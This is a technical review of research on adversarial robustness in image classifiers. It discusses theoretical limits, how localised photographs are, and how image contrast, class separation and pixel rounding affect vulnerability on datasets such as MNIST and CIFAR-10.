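The theorem also covers human vision. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who can label each picture on a screen or leave it unlabelled. Nearly all possible pictures look like static, so the person would probably leave at least half of them unlabelled. Small changes could then turn most of the labelled pictures into unlabelled ones. To illustrate, they overlay a thin line drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on static, which alters few pixels but adds an object that people recognise.

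Dai and Gifford's limit also applies to people, who still recognise ordinary photographs after small changes. It therefore can't rule out a classifier that is as robust as people are on photographs. Photographs make up a vanishingly small share of the pictures that Dai and Gifford count.

### Why real images may escape the theorems

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and they become more alike as resolution rises. If the earlier pixels confine each new pixel value to a range of width 0.2, the images fill a volume of only 0.2^d, so the highest density, U, is at least 5^d. U therefore grows exponentially with image size and can outweigh the exponential term in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues.

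In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) call a class "concentrated" if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most C·exp(−a·d), for some constant C and rate a. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that if a classifier withstands all L2 changes up to ε on nearly all images, at least one class must be localised with a rate of ε. If all classes are equally common, every class must be.

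The proof relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its boundary. Pal and colleagues scale images to fit in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Removing an outer layer of thickness ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of the ball's volume, which is less than exp(−εd). For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, only about 10⁻³⁶ of the volume remains. A similar limit holds for regions of other shapes. An image is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label, so the safe images must fit into this tiny fraction of the region's volume.

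Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if the classes' regions are also more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. It assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region. In practice nobody knows these regions exactly, and the proof gives no general method for finding such a classifier.

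This result is consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives no information about strongly localised classes. Pal and colleagues construct an example on a sphere where one class is packed tightly around a point. That class's density has no upper limit, so the theorem's bound is useless, and a single flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

### How localised photographs are

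Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the localisation of their seed, food and AI-generated images, shrunk to between 32 and 96 pixels a side. For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. They then fitted a box along these directions around all the sample images and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d.

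The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ), so a larger λ means a thinner box.

| Average λ per class | 32 px | 48 px | 64 px | 96 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

On VegSeed, the mean side length falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 pixels. The volume therefore shrinks faster than exponentially as d rises, because λ also increases.

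At 64 pixels, d is 12,288, so a typical VegSeed class has a box with a volume of exp(−1.82 × 12,288), or about 10⁻⁹⁷¹³. The density must average 1/volume within the box, so U is at least about 10⁹⁷¹³. The most robust 64-pixel network on this dataset failed on 90% of images at an MSE of 0.000667, which is an L2 norm of 2.86. At that norm, exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, and multiplying by U gives roughly 10⁹⁷⁰⁰. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is therefore about 1 − 10⁹⁷⁰⁰, which is negative and so excludes no probability.

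The guarantee is above zero only if the MSE exceeds about λ/π, or 0.58. An attacker allowed an MSE of 0.25 can already turn any picture plain grey.

The estimates of λ are open to question, however. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, and a box in d directions has zero volume unless there are more samples than directions. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered copies of each seed photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

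The number of samples per direction also falls from about ten at 32 pixels to just over one at 96, where d is 27,648. With so few samples, the last principal components show almost no variation even if the class varies equally in every direction. This makes the box too thin. The error grows with image size, so it may account for part of the rise in λ.

The box may also not contain the whole class. Even with 30,000 independent images and directions chosen in advance, a new image would fall outside the sampled range in about two of the 27,648 directions on average. With only 300 original photographs, it would probably fall outside in many more. The box can also include large empty corners, which make the estimated volume too large. Testing how many photographs not used to build the box fall inside it would help show how serious these errors are.

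The theorem remains uninformative even if the estimates of λ are badly wrong. At the MSE of 0.000667, the guarantee falls to zero when λ is 0.0023, and the estimate is almost 800 times as large. The increase of λ with image size is less certain than the conclusion that photographs fill very little of the cube.

The measurements do not show that a robust classifier exists either. The box around all VegSeed classes has a λ of 1.35 at 64 pixels, so much of the localisation is common to the whole dataset and does not separate the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check the separation that Pal and colleagues require. Their own networks became easier to fool per pixel as resolution rose, even though the estimated localisation increased.

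Other researchers have tried to estimate the best possible robustness from samples of a dataset, and *It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys their work. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this work used only low-resolution datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it can't show what happens when the resolution of the same images increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry but doubts that they explain practical attacks by themselves.

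*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a geometric result, an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, to prove that convolutional networks of any constant depth and any width have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The proof covers only untrained networks, so it doesn't rule out that training could remove the weakness.

### Intrinsic dimension

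Volume is one way to describe how little of the cube a dataset uses. Another is its intrinsic dimension. If the images vary in m independent directions, the number of other images within a small distance r of a given image grows as r^m, so the distances to an image's nearest neighbours provide an estimate of m. Local principal component analysis (PCA) instead counts the directions that account for most of the variation among nearby images. Haldar and colleagues applied three estimators:

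| | d | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

All the estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below d, but which dataset has the higher estimate depends on the method. The two neighbour-based methods give CIFAR-10 about twice the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, while local PCA gives it a quarter of MNIST's.

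A 2017 paper by Amsaleg and colleagues, which *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* cites, links higher intrinsic dimension to greater vulnerability to attacks. Haldar and colleagues instead emphasise the gap between d and the intrinsic dimension.

The gap matters for what they call off-manifold attacks, which move an image in directions in which the training images never vary. In one example, slight changes to the background of a handwritten 5 make a network classify it as a 3, while a person still sees a 5. An on-manifold attack stays among the kinds of image in the dataset and may mislead a person as well. Both kinds occur in practice. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found lay exactly on the sphere from which the training data were drawn, so an attacker doesn't always need to leave the data manifold.

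Haldar and colleagues also disagree with earlier work by Melamed and colleagues about why trained networks respond to unused directions. Melamed and colleagues studied images that lie in a flat subspace and attributed this weakness to random starting weights that training leaves in place. Haldar and colleagues argue that those weights stop mattering once training has fully converged. In their model, the weakness persists because the network learns to respond to how the clusters are offset in the unused directions.

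The gap between d and the intrinsic dimension can explain why undefended networks do worse on enlarged digits, since copying pixels raises only d. It can't explain the difference in robustness between the 56×56 digits and CIFAR-10. By the maximum likelihood estimates, the gap is about 3,120 for the digits and 3,040 for CIFAR-10, yet the digit classifier was much more robust. CIFAR-10's higher intrinsic dimension, lower contrast and smaller distances between classes may contribute to the difference.

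## How contrast changes the effective size of a perturbation

Contrast affects attacks more directly than image size does. A perturbation budget is a fixed amount of brightness, so in a low-contrast image it allows a larger change relative to the image's differences in brightness. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a simple change of contrast.

### Rescaling the images and the budget

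Suppose someone rescales every image in a dataset around a grey level m by a factor c:

x′ = m + c(x − m).

With c = 0.5, each pixel value moves halfway towards m. If an attacker then adds a change δ to the new image, the result is

x′ + δ = m + c(x + δ/c − m).

Adding δ to an image after scaling its contrast by c gives exactly the same picture as adding δ/c to the original image and then scaling it the same way.

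Any classifier for the rescaled images can also classify the originals if they are rescaled first. Its robust accuracy on the originals at a budget of ε/c equals its robust accuracy on the rescaled images at ε. The conversion also works in reverse, so the best achievable robustness follows the same rule. This rule holds for L∞ and L2 budgets, but an MSE budget is divided by c² instead of c.

Halving an image's contrast makes a perturbation budget of 8/255 as large, relative to the contrast, as a budget of 16/255 was before. For example, two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.45 and 0.55. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can reduce the difference between them by 0.063, which is 31% of the original difference but 63% of the reduced one.

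| Contrast of the new images | Equivalent of 2/255 | Equivalent of 4/255 | Equivalent of 8/255 | Equivalent of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| 1× | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| 2×, without clipping | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |

The rule fails when the contrast is doubled, because some pixel values are clipped. With m = 0.5, greys of 0.8 and 0.9 both become white, so no classifier can tell them apart. On MNIST, doubling the contrast changes only the greys at the edges of the strokes. Most pixels are already black or white, so the gap between ink and background cannot grow.

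Halving the contrast loses no detail, but the limits on pixel values still matter a little. An attacker can only lighten a black MNIST pixel. At half contrast the same pixel has a value of 0.25, so the attacker can lighten or darken it. This gives the attacker slightly more freedom than the doubled budget implies.

Training may also fail to find the equivalent classifier, because that classifier's first layer needs weights 1/c times as large and the usual starting weights don't adjust for this. If the network first subtracts the dataset's average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, the first layer receives the same numbers at any contrast and training proceeds as before.

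The rule also assumes that the attacker changes the image after the rescaling. If a classifier raises the contrast of an already perturbed image, it magnifies the perturbation by the same factor, so this does not make it more robust, apart from any effect of clipping.

### Networks retrained at three contrast levels

Pan and Zufelt tested half, original and double contrast with the same datasets, networks and attacks as in their size experiment, training a new network for each contrast. Clean accuracy hardly changed:

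| Dataset | 0.5× | 1× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.97% | 98.34% | 98.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13% | 74.57% | 72.15% |
| ImageNet | 69.54% | 70.12% | 67.98% |

(The table omits CIFAR-10 because the paper gives two different figures for the original images and none for doubled contrast.)

The accuracy of the undefended MNIST networks differed much more under attack. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower at half contrast than at the other settings, and 2 to 4 points lower at original contrast than at double contrast. Under FGSM at 16/255, the gap at half contrast was 33 points. Results on Fashion-MNIST were very similar. On both CIFAR datasets, robustness mostly rose with contrast. The undefended ImageNet networks dropped below 5% accuracy at every contrast, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion from them.

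If the ε/c rule holds, the half-contrast network at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 should be as accurate as the original-contrast network at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, respectively. Pan and Zufelt plot these accuracies as curves and give only a few of the gaps between networks as numbers, but those are enough for a rough check. At 2/255, the half-contrast network faces the equivalent of 4/255 and the double-contrast network the equivalent of 1/255. If accuracy falls at a steady rate over that range, the half-contrast network should score below the original by about twice as much as the double-contrast network scores above it.

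Gaps of 7 to 8 points and 2 to 4 points are roughly in line with this, but the test is weak. The figures must be approximate, because half contrast cannot trail both other settings by the same margin if those settings differ by 2 to 4 points. Doubled contrast's advantage of 2 to 4 points is also surprisingly large for images that are already almost black and white.

The 33-point gap at 16/255 is in the direction the rule predicts. By that rule, 16/255 at half contrast is equivalent to 32/255 at original contrast, which is more than Pan and Zufelt tested on the original images. But they also found that accuracy fell more steeply with budget at double contrast than at original contrast, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

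Pan and Zufelt suggest instead that higher contrast helps by making edges and other features more visible, so the network classifies images more easily and is harder to mislead. The clean accuracies give this little support. Halving the contrast lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 the half-contrast network was the most accurate of the three. Pan and Zufelt also cite a 2016 experiment in which Dodge and Karam blended images with grey, which is the same as lowering c, and found that accuracy fell only at very low contrast. The ε/c rule explains both observations, since rescaling removes no information but makes a fixed budget more powerful.

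Doubling the contrast sometimes gave lower accuracy than leaving it unchanged. This happened in several cases on MNIST at 2/255, such as FGSM against a compression defence, and in several on the CIFAR datasets at 16/255, such as PGD against JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. Pan and Zufelt think that too much contrast destroys features the network needs. The loss of about 2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is consistent with this, and clipping is the obvious cause. Chance may also explain some of the results for undefended networks, which have little accuracy left at 16/255.

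The effect of contrast also depends on the defence. With total variance minimisation, a defence that smooths the image, higher contrast gave higher accuracy on ImageNet against every attack at every budget. With JPEG compression, the original contrast gave the lowest accuracy against BIM and PGD. The ε/c rule may not hold for JPEG, because JPEG rounds by fixed amounts that don't shrink with the contrast.

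All these results come from retrained networks, so they exclude the accuracy lost solely because training and test images differ. That loss can be large. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a classifier trained on dark SVHN photographs of house numbers and tested on bright ones scored almost 40 points lower than a classifier whose training simulated such changes. In a similar test with contrast, the gap was almost 30 points.

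### How far apart the classes are

Rescaling contrast by a factor of c multiplies the distance between any two images by c, including images of different classes. Comparing a perturbation budget with the distance between classes is therefore a more general way to judge its size, and it works even across datasets that are not rescaled versions of each other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in L∞. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The last two columns of the table use the most common budgets for these datasets. Yang and colleagues used smaller budgets for MNIST (0.1) and Restricted ImageNet (0.005).

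| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Average distance, training to training | Usual budget ε | Smallest training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 8/255 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 | 8/255 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 4/255 | 5.7 |

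If two images are more than 2ε apart, no image lies within ε of both. In all four datasets, images of different classes are farther apart than this, so the usual budgets don't allow any two of them to be perturbed into the same image. MNIST has the widest separation, but its budget is so large that it has the least room to spare.

Yang and colleagues left out a few faulty images. In SVHN, they removed three of 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and a very noisy one. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appeared twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two others were very noisy. Including the duplicates would reduce the smallest distance between images with different labels to 0.

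Halving the contrast would also halve the distances between images of different classes. CIFAR-10's smallest distance would fall to 0.106, still above the 0.063 needed to prevent overlap between their perturbed versions at a budget of 8/255. SVHN's would fall to 0.047, so some images of different classes could be perturbed into the same image.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a robust classifier exists, much like the one Pal and colleagues describe. Yang and colleagues' version picks the class that contains the nearest image. A change smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same.

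However, the proof needs the separation to hold for every possible image of each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A larger sample could contain closer pairs. The distances also do not show where people would draw the line between classes. In the 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks of size 8/255, well within CIFAR-10's measured separation, made about 7% of its test images unrecognisable or similar to another class.

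Yang and colleagues also showed that ordinary networks can represent such classifiers. They trained networks on the test images, so the results show what the networks can compute but are not a fair test of accuracy. Accuracy under attack reached 99.98% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

Networks that weren't trained on the test images did much worse on two of these datasets. The table shows the best results among ten training methods against a strong variant of PGD that targets each wrong label in turn.

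| Dataset | Budget | Average class separation | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.990 | 98.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.479 | 46.05% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.264 | 52.82% |
| Restricted ImageNet, at 64×64 | 0.005 | 0.492 | 82.00% |

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same image size, number of classes and perturbation budget. SVHN's classes are only about half as far apart as CIFAR-10's, yet its classifiers were slightly more robust. The distance between classes therefore does not determine how robust trained networks are. Digits may be easier to learn than animals and vehicles. Kunhardt and colleagues also found a difference between digits and objects when both tasks used the same blended pictures.

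The average distances also depend little on the labels. When Yang and colleagues assigned random labels to CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest training image with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. The average mostly reflects how far apart any two pictures are, which depends on the range of their pixel values. The smallest distance fell more, from 0.212 to 0.125, so the closest pairs tend to share a class.

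Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is generalisation, which means getting robustness on training images to carry over to new ones. With dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, their best robust accuracy rose from 52.82% to 58.53% on SVHN and from 46.05% to 49.72% on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the problem as learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

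### What simple classifiers can do with the separation

Even when classes are far apart, some types of classifier may be unable to use the full distance between them. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives a limit on the robustness of linear classifiers. If a linear classifier assigns one of two labels by the sign of w·x + b, the L2 distance from x to its boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

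For two equally common classes with average images μ₁ and μ₂, a classifier without errors has an average distance to the boundary of

w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖₂),

which is never more than half the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. Allowing for an error rate R and images with an L2 norm of at most M, and setting b to 0, the limit becomes

½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR.

Fawzi and colleagues call the part that depends only on the two class averages a measure of distinguishability. This measure can be small even when individual images of the two classes are far apart, because objects appear in different places and averaging blurs them. Rescaling the images by c multiplies the distinguishability by c, which agrees with the ε/c rule.

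Their example uses square images that contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, but an L2 change of √d·a, where d is the number of pixels, fools it. For 2×2 images with a = 0.05, that is 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixel values, can detect the direction of the line and withstands changes of up to 0.71.

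The line has strong contrast in both cases, but the linear classifier relies on a faint difference in overall brightness. High contrast in a picture only helps if the classifier uses the high-contrast features.

Fawzi and colleagues applied their limits to the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST and to aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. They trained support vector machines, the most flexible of which compared each image with stored training examples.

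| L2 distance, images scaled to norm 1 | Digits | Aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Limit for an error-free linear classifier | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Limit for an error-free quadratic classifier | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Measured, linear | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Measured, quadratic | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Measured, most flexible | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The digits are about 1.8 times as far apart as the photographs, but the most flexible classifier is about five times as robust on them, so greater separation explains only part of the digits' advantage. The limits are also loose. The linear classifier mislabelled 14.5% of the training photographs, and at that error rate the term 2MR alone adds 0.29 to its limit, far more than the measured value of 0.04. The quadratic limit is well above any measured value and mainly shows that better quadratic classifiers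 might exist.

These distances cannot be compared directly with those of Yang and colleagues, because Fawzi and colleagues scaled each image to an L2 norm of 1. That scaling removes the effect of multiplying every pixel value by the same factor, but not the effect of changing the contrast around a mid-grey.

### Classes designed to be close together or far apart

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, varied the separation deliberately. They built three datasets with the same image size, 11 classes each, and 1,000 training and 50 test images per class:

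- In the style dataset, the classes are photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs. Two versions of one photograph often differ less than two photographs in the same style.
- The content dataset has 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- The band dataset consists of random pixels. Each class has its own range of brightness, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47 out of 255.

They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset and attacked it with FGSM. The band classifier was the most robust and the style classifier the least, as Li and colleagues had predicted from the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness.

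The band images have very low contrast in the usual sense, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 within each image. Yet they are the hardest to attack, because the classes differ in average brightness and the network can combine evidence from all the pixels. So low contrast within images doesn't make a dataset fragile if something else separates its classes. Rescaling lowers robustness because it shrinks the differences between classes as well as those within each image.

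The experiment has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues chose FGSM, a weak attack, to keep the differences visible, and a stronger attack might change the ranking. They assumed, without firmly establishing it, that the content dataset's distance ratio lay between the other two. The three tasks also differ in much more than distance, and the band task is artificially simple. Li and colleagues propose generating realistic datasets with a chosen ratio as a better test.

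### Medical scans and low-light photographs

In some real images, the differences between classes are faint. If a lesion is only 0.05 brighter than the tissue around it, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can remove the difference by darkening the lesion and lightening its surroundings. The ε/c rule therefore gives a reason to expect medical image classifiers to be vulnerable. A direct test would rescale the contrast of the same scans and retrain a network at each level, but most of the evidence comes from medical images at their original contrast.

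*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a radiology paper, cites attacks that reduced the accuracy of a brain tumour classifier from 87% to below 12%. Undefended classifiers for ordinary photographs do no better under attack, so this drop doesn't show that scans are especially fragile.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that Ma and colleagues directly compared medical images with natural photographs and found the medical images significantly more vulnerable. They suggested that medical images contain complex, fine-grained features that may make the loss more sensitive to small changes, and that networks designed for natural photographs may have more parameters than a medical task needs. Neither explanation involves contrast, but it could also contribute.

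*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) is more relevant to the question. Its network looks for low-contrast objects in CT scans of a test object to judge image quality. Small perturbations disrupted its detection of these objects more than its estimates of their positions. Adversarial training made both more robust, especially at perturbation budgets between 0.001 and 0.1, so low contrast did not prevent adversarial training from helping.

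Image size can also be confused with contrast in medical data. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) covers networks that reconstruct scans, where the attacker tries to produce a false structure in the image rather than a wrong label. Attacks caused worse distortions on data from several receiver coils than on data from one. The paper attributes this to the attacker being able to spread the change over more values, which would make vulnerability depend on dimension.

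Research on dark photographs sometimes uses the word "attack" in a different sense. In *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026), the attack is simulated camera noise used to train a network that brightens dark pictures. Better results against such noise don't show that a classifier can withstand evasion attacks, which do far more damage than random noise of the same size.

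## Why near-black-and-white pixels make robustness easier

Linear rescaling changes every difference in brightness by the same factor. Other changes to a dataset's pixel values are less uniform, such as moving mid-greys towards black or white. In MNIST, an extreme case, about 82% of pixel values are near 0 (black) and 8% are near 1 (white), according to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019).

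Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding restores both. But the same attacker can raise a pixel from 0.45 to 0.75, which rounding turns white. A pixel with value v is safe if

|v − 0.5| > ε.

If each pixel is rounded to 0 or 1, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can't change the rounded value of pixels below 0.2 or above 0.8. If every pixel in a dataset is already exactly 0 or 1, rounding undoes all L∞ changes smaller than 0.5, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

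Rounding pixels to black or white does not guarantee robustness to L2 attacks. An attacker with an L2 budget of 4.5 can raise about 80 black pixels just past 0.5, because 80 × 0.5² is about 4.5². Rounding then turns these pixels white, which makes the change larger.

### Thresholds in trained networks

Mądry and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on MNIST learned to threshold pixel values, although it was not designed to. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were used, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, so its output is 0 whenever x is below β/α. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε therefore cannot affect the output for a pixel that starts more than ε below β/α.

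They tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the network on every test image. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had more success with a fixed first layer that computes ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this layer gave an ordinarily trained MNIST network nearly the best robustness known at the time.

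The size of the attacker's budget, ε, may explain part of the difference. With Schmidt and colleagues' layer, a black pixel gives 0 in both channels whatever the attacker does. A white pixel gives 1 − ε and ε, which the attacker can lower to 1 − 2ε and 0. At ε = 0.1, the first channel falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, but at ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The layer therefore protects the background much better than the strokes, whereas rounding protects both.

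Thresholds can also make a network look more robust than it is. Their output is flat over a wide range of inputs, so the gradient there is zero and PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to change. This is called gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found threshold filters in MNIST networks trained against L∞ attacks, but not in those trained against L2 or L1 attacks. The L∞ network resisted gradient attacks well but did poorly against decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. The number of threshold filters did not reliably predict how much masking occurred.

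Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also kept good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5. They measured this with PGD, so the true accuracy may be lower. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that MNIST was still far from solved, because small changes that meant nothing to a person could fool every existing network. They proposed a classifier that learns a separate model of the images of each digit and compares a new image with each model. Most of the changes that fooled it also made the image look more like a different digit to a person.

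### Why binary pixels need fewer training examples

Schmidt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why robustness is easier to learn from binary images. They compare two artificial datasets, each with two classes.

In the first, the average images of the two classes are θ and −θ, with entries of typical size 1. Each pixel has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels. This noise is larger than the signal in any one pixel, but a linear classifier can add up the evidence from all the pixels, so a single training image is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

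Robustness takes more data because averaging n training images to get the classifier's weights leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight. An L∞ attacker can exploit all d of these errors to gain about ε·d·σ/√n, while the signal contributes about d. The number of training images must therefore exceed roughly ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better.

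In the second dataset, every pixel is −1 or 1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. As in the first dataset, one training image is enough for good clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. Rounding each pixel to −1 or 1 before classifying the image undoes any change smaller than 1 (0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale), so a classifier that does this needs only one training image to be robust as well.

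The experiments support this. The fixed threshold layer greatly reduced the number of training images MNIST networks needed to reach a given robust accuracy, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Rounding the pixels of colour images

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested rounding as a defence on five datasets. To round to k evenly spaced levels, they used

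T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. They attacked the rounding and the network together, replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The table shows networks that had already had adversarial training, before and after adding two-level rounding. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean, no rounding | Robust, no rounding | Clean, two levels | Robust, two levels |
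|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.26% | 71.53% | 82.68% | 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.25% | 45.50% | 74.59% | 34.30% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 94.11% | 74.34% | 68.43% | 55.55% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 96.40% | 5.20% | 56.20% | 11.90% |

On MNIST, rounding removed more than half of the errors under attack and hardly affected clean accuracy. It also raised the robust accuracy of an undefended network from 0% to 75.39%. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered both the clean and robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. Since the two datasets have the same image size, the benefit depends on the pixel values rather than the number of pixels.

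Rounding pixels to more levels preserves more detail but also creates more boundaries that an attacker can push pixels across. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks retrained on rounded images, without adversarial training, and attacked with a budget of 2/255. The second column is calculated assuming pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Levels per colour channel | Values that a change of 2/255 can move to another level | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
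|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| 8 | 11% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 16 | 24% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 32 | 49% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 100% | 95.01% | 4.20% |

Even when pixels are rounded to two levels, the attack succeeds on many images, because a change of 2/255 can push a pixel near the threshold across it and flip its rounded value from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the levels to fit each dataset, so that fewer pixels would lie near a boundary. This helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the best choice of two levels gave the adversarially trained network 73.63% robust accuracy, slightly more than without rounding. On CIFAR-10, a palette of 300 colours gave 46.90%, compared with 45.50% without rounding.

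The paper explains the difference between datasets by counting the pixels an attacker can push to another level. A typical MNIST digit has 47 such pixels out of 784, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 10¹⁴, possible rounded images. (The paper gives the number of images as 47, but its formula implies 2⁴⁷.) For a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and a palette of 300 colours, the same calculation gives about 10⁶⁸⁴ images.

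When an attacker can flip only a few pixels, a computer can check every possible rounded image and prove that the label never changes. Chen and colleagues proved this for 96.43% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1, but for only 4.31% at 0.3. At 0.3, 95.67% of the images had too many combinations to check, so the low figure does not mean that the defence fails on them.

### Making CIFAR-10 more binary

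MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values, so Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values within each dataset and trained new networks on each version. The attacker perturbs the images after they have been transformed, so these experiments test the effect of the data, not of a defence.

A reversible transformation of the images doesn't change the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier can undo it first, but it can reduce robustness. In one theoretical example, the label of a noise image depends on a single pixel, which makes the task hard to attack. A reversible transformation can make the label depend on the average of all the pixels instead. At CIFAR size, an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 then succeeds on at least 92% of images.

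For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

A level p of 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push pixel values towards 0 and 1, and lower levels pull them towards 0.5. At level 16, for example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.91, since |2x − 1| = 0.2, 0.2^(1/8) ≈ 0.82, and 0.82/2 + 0.5 = 0.91.

| Original value | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 16 | Level ∞ |
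|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

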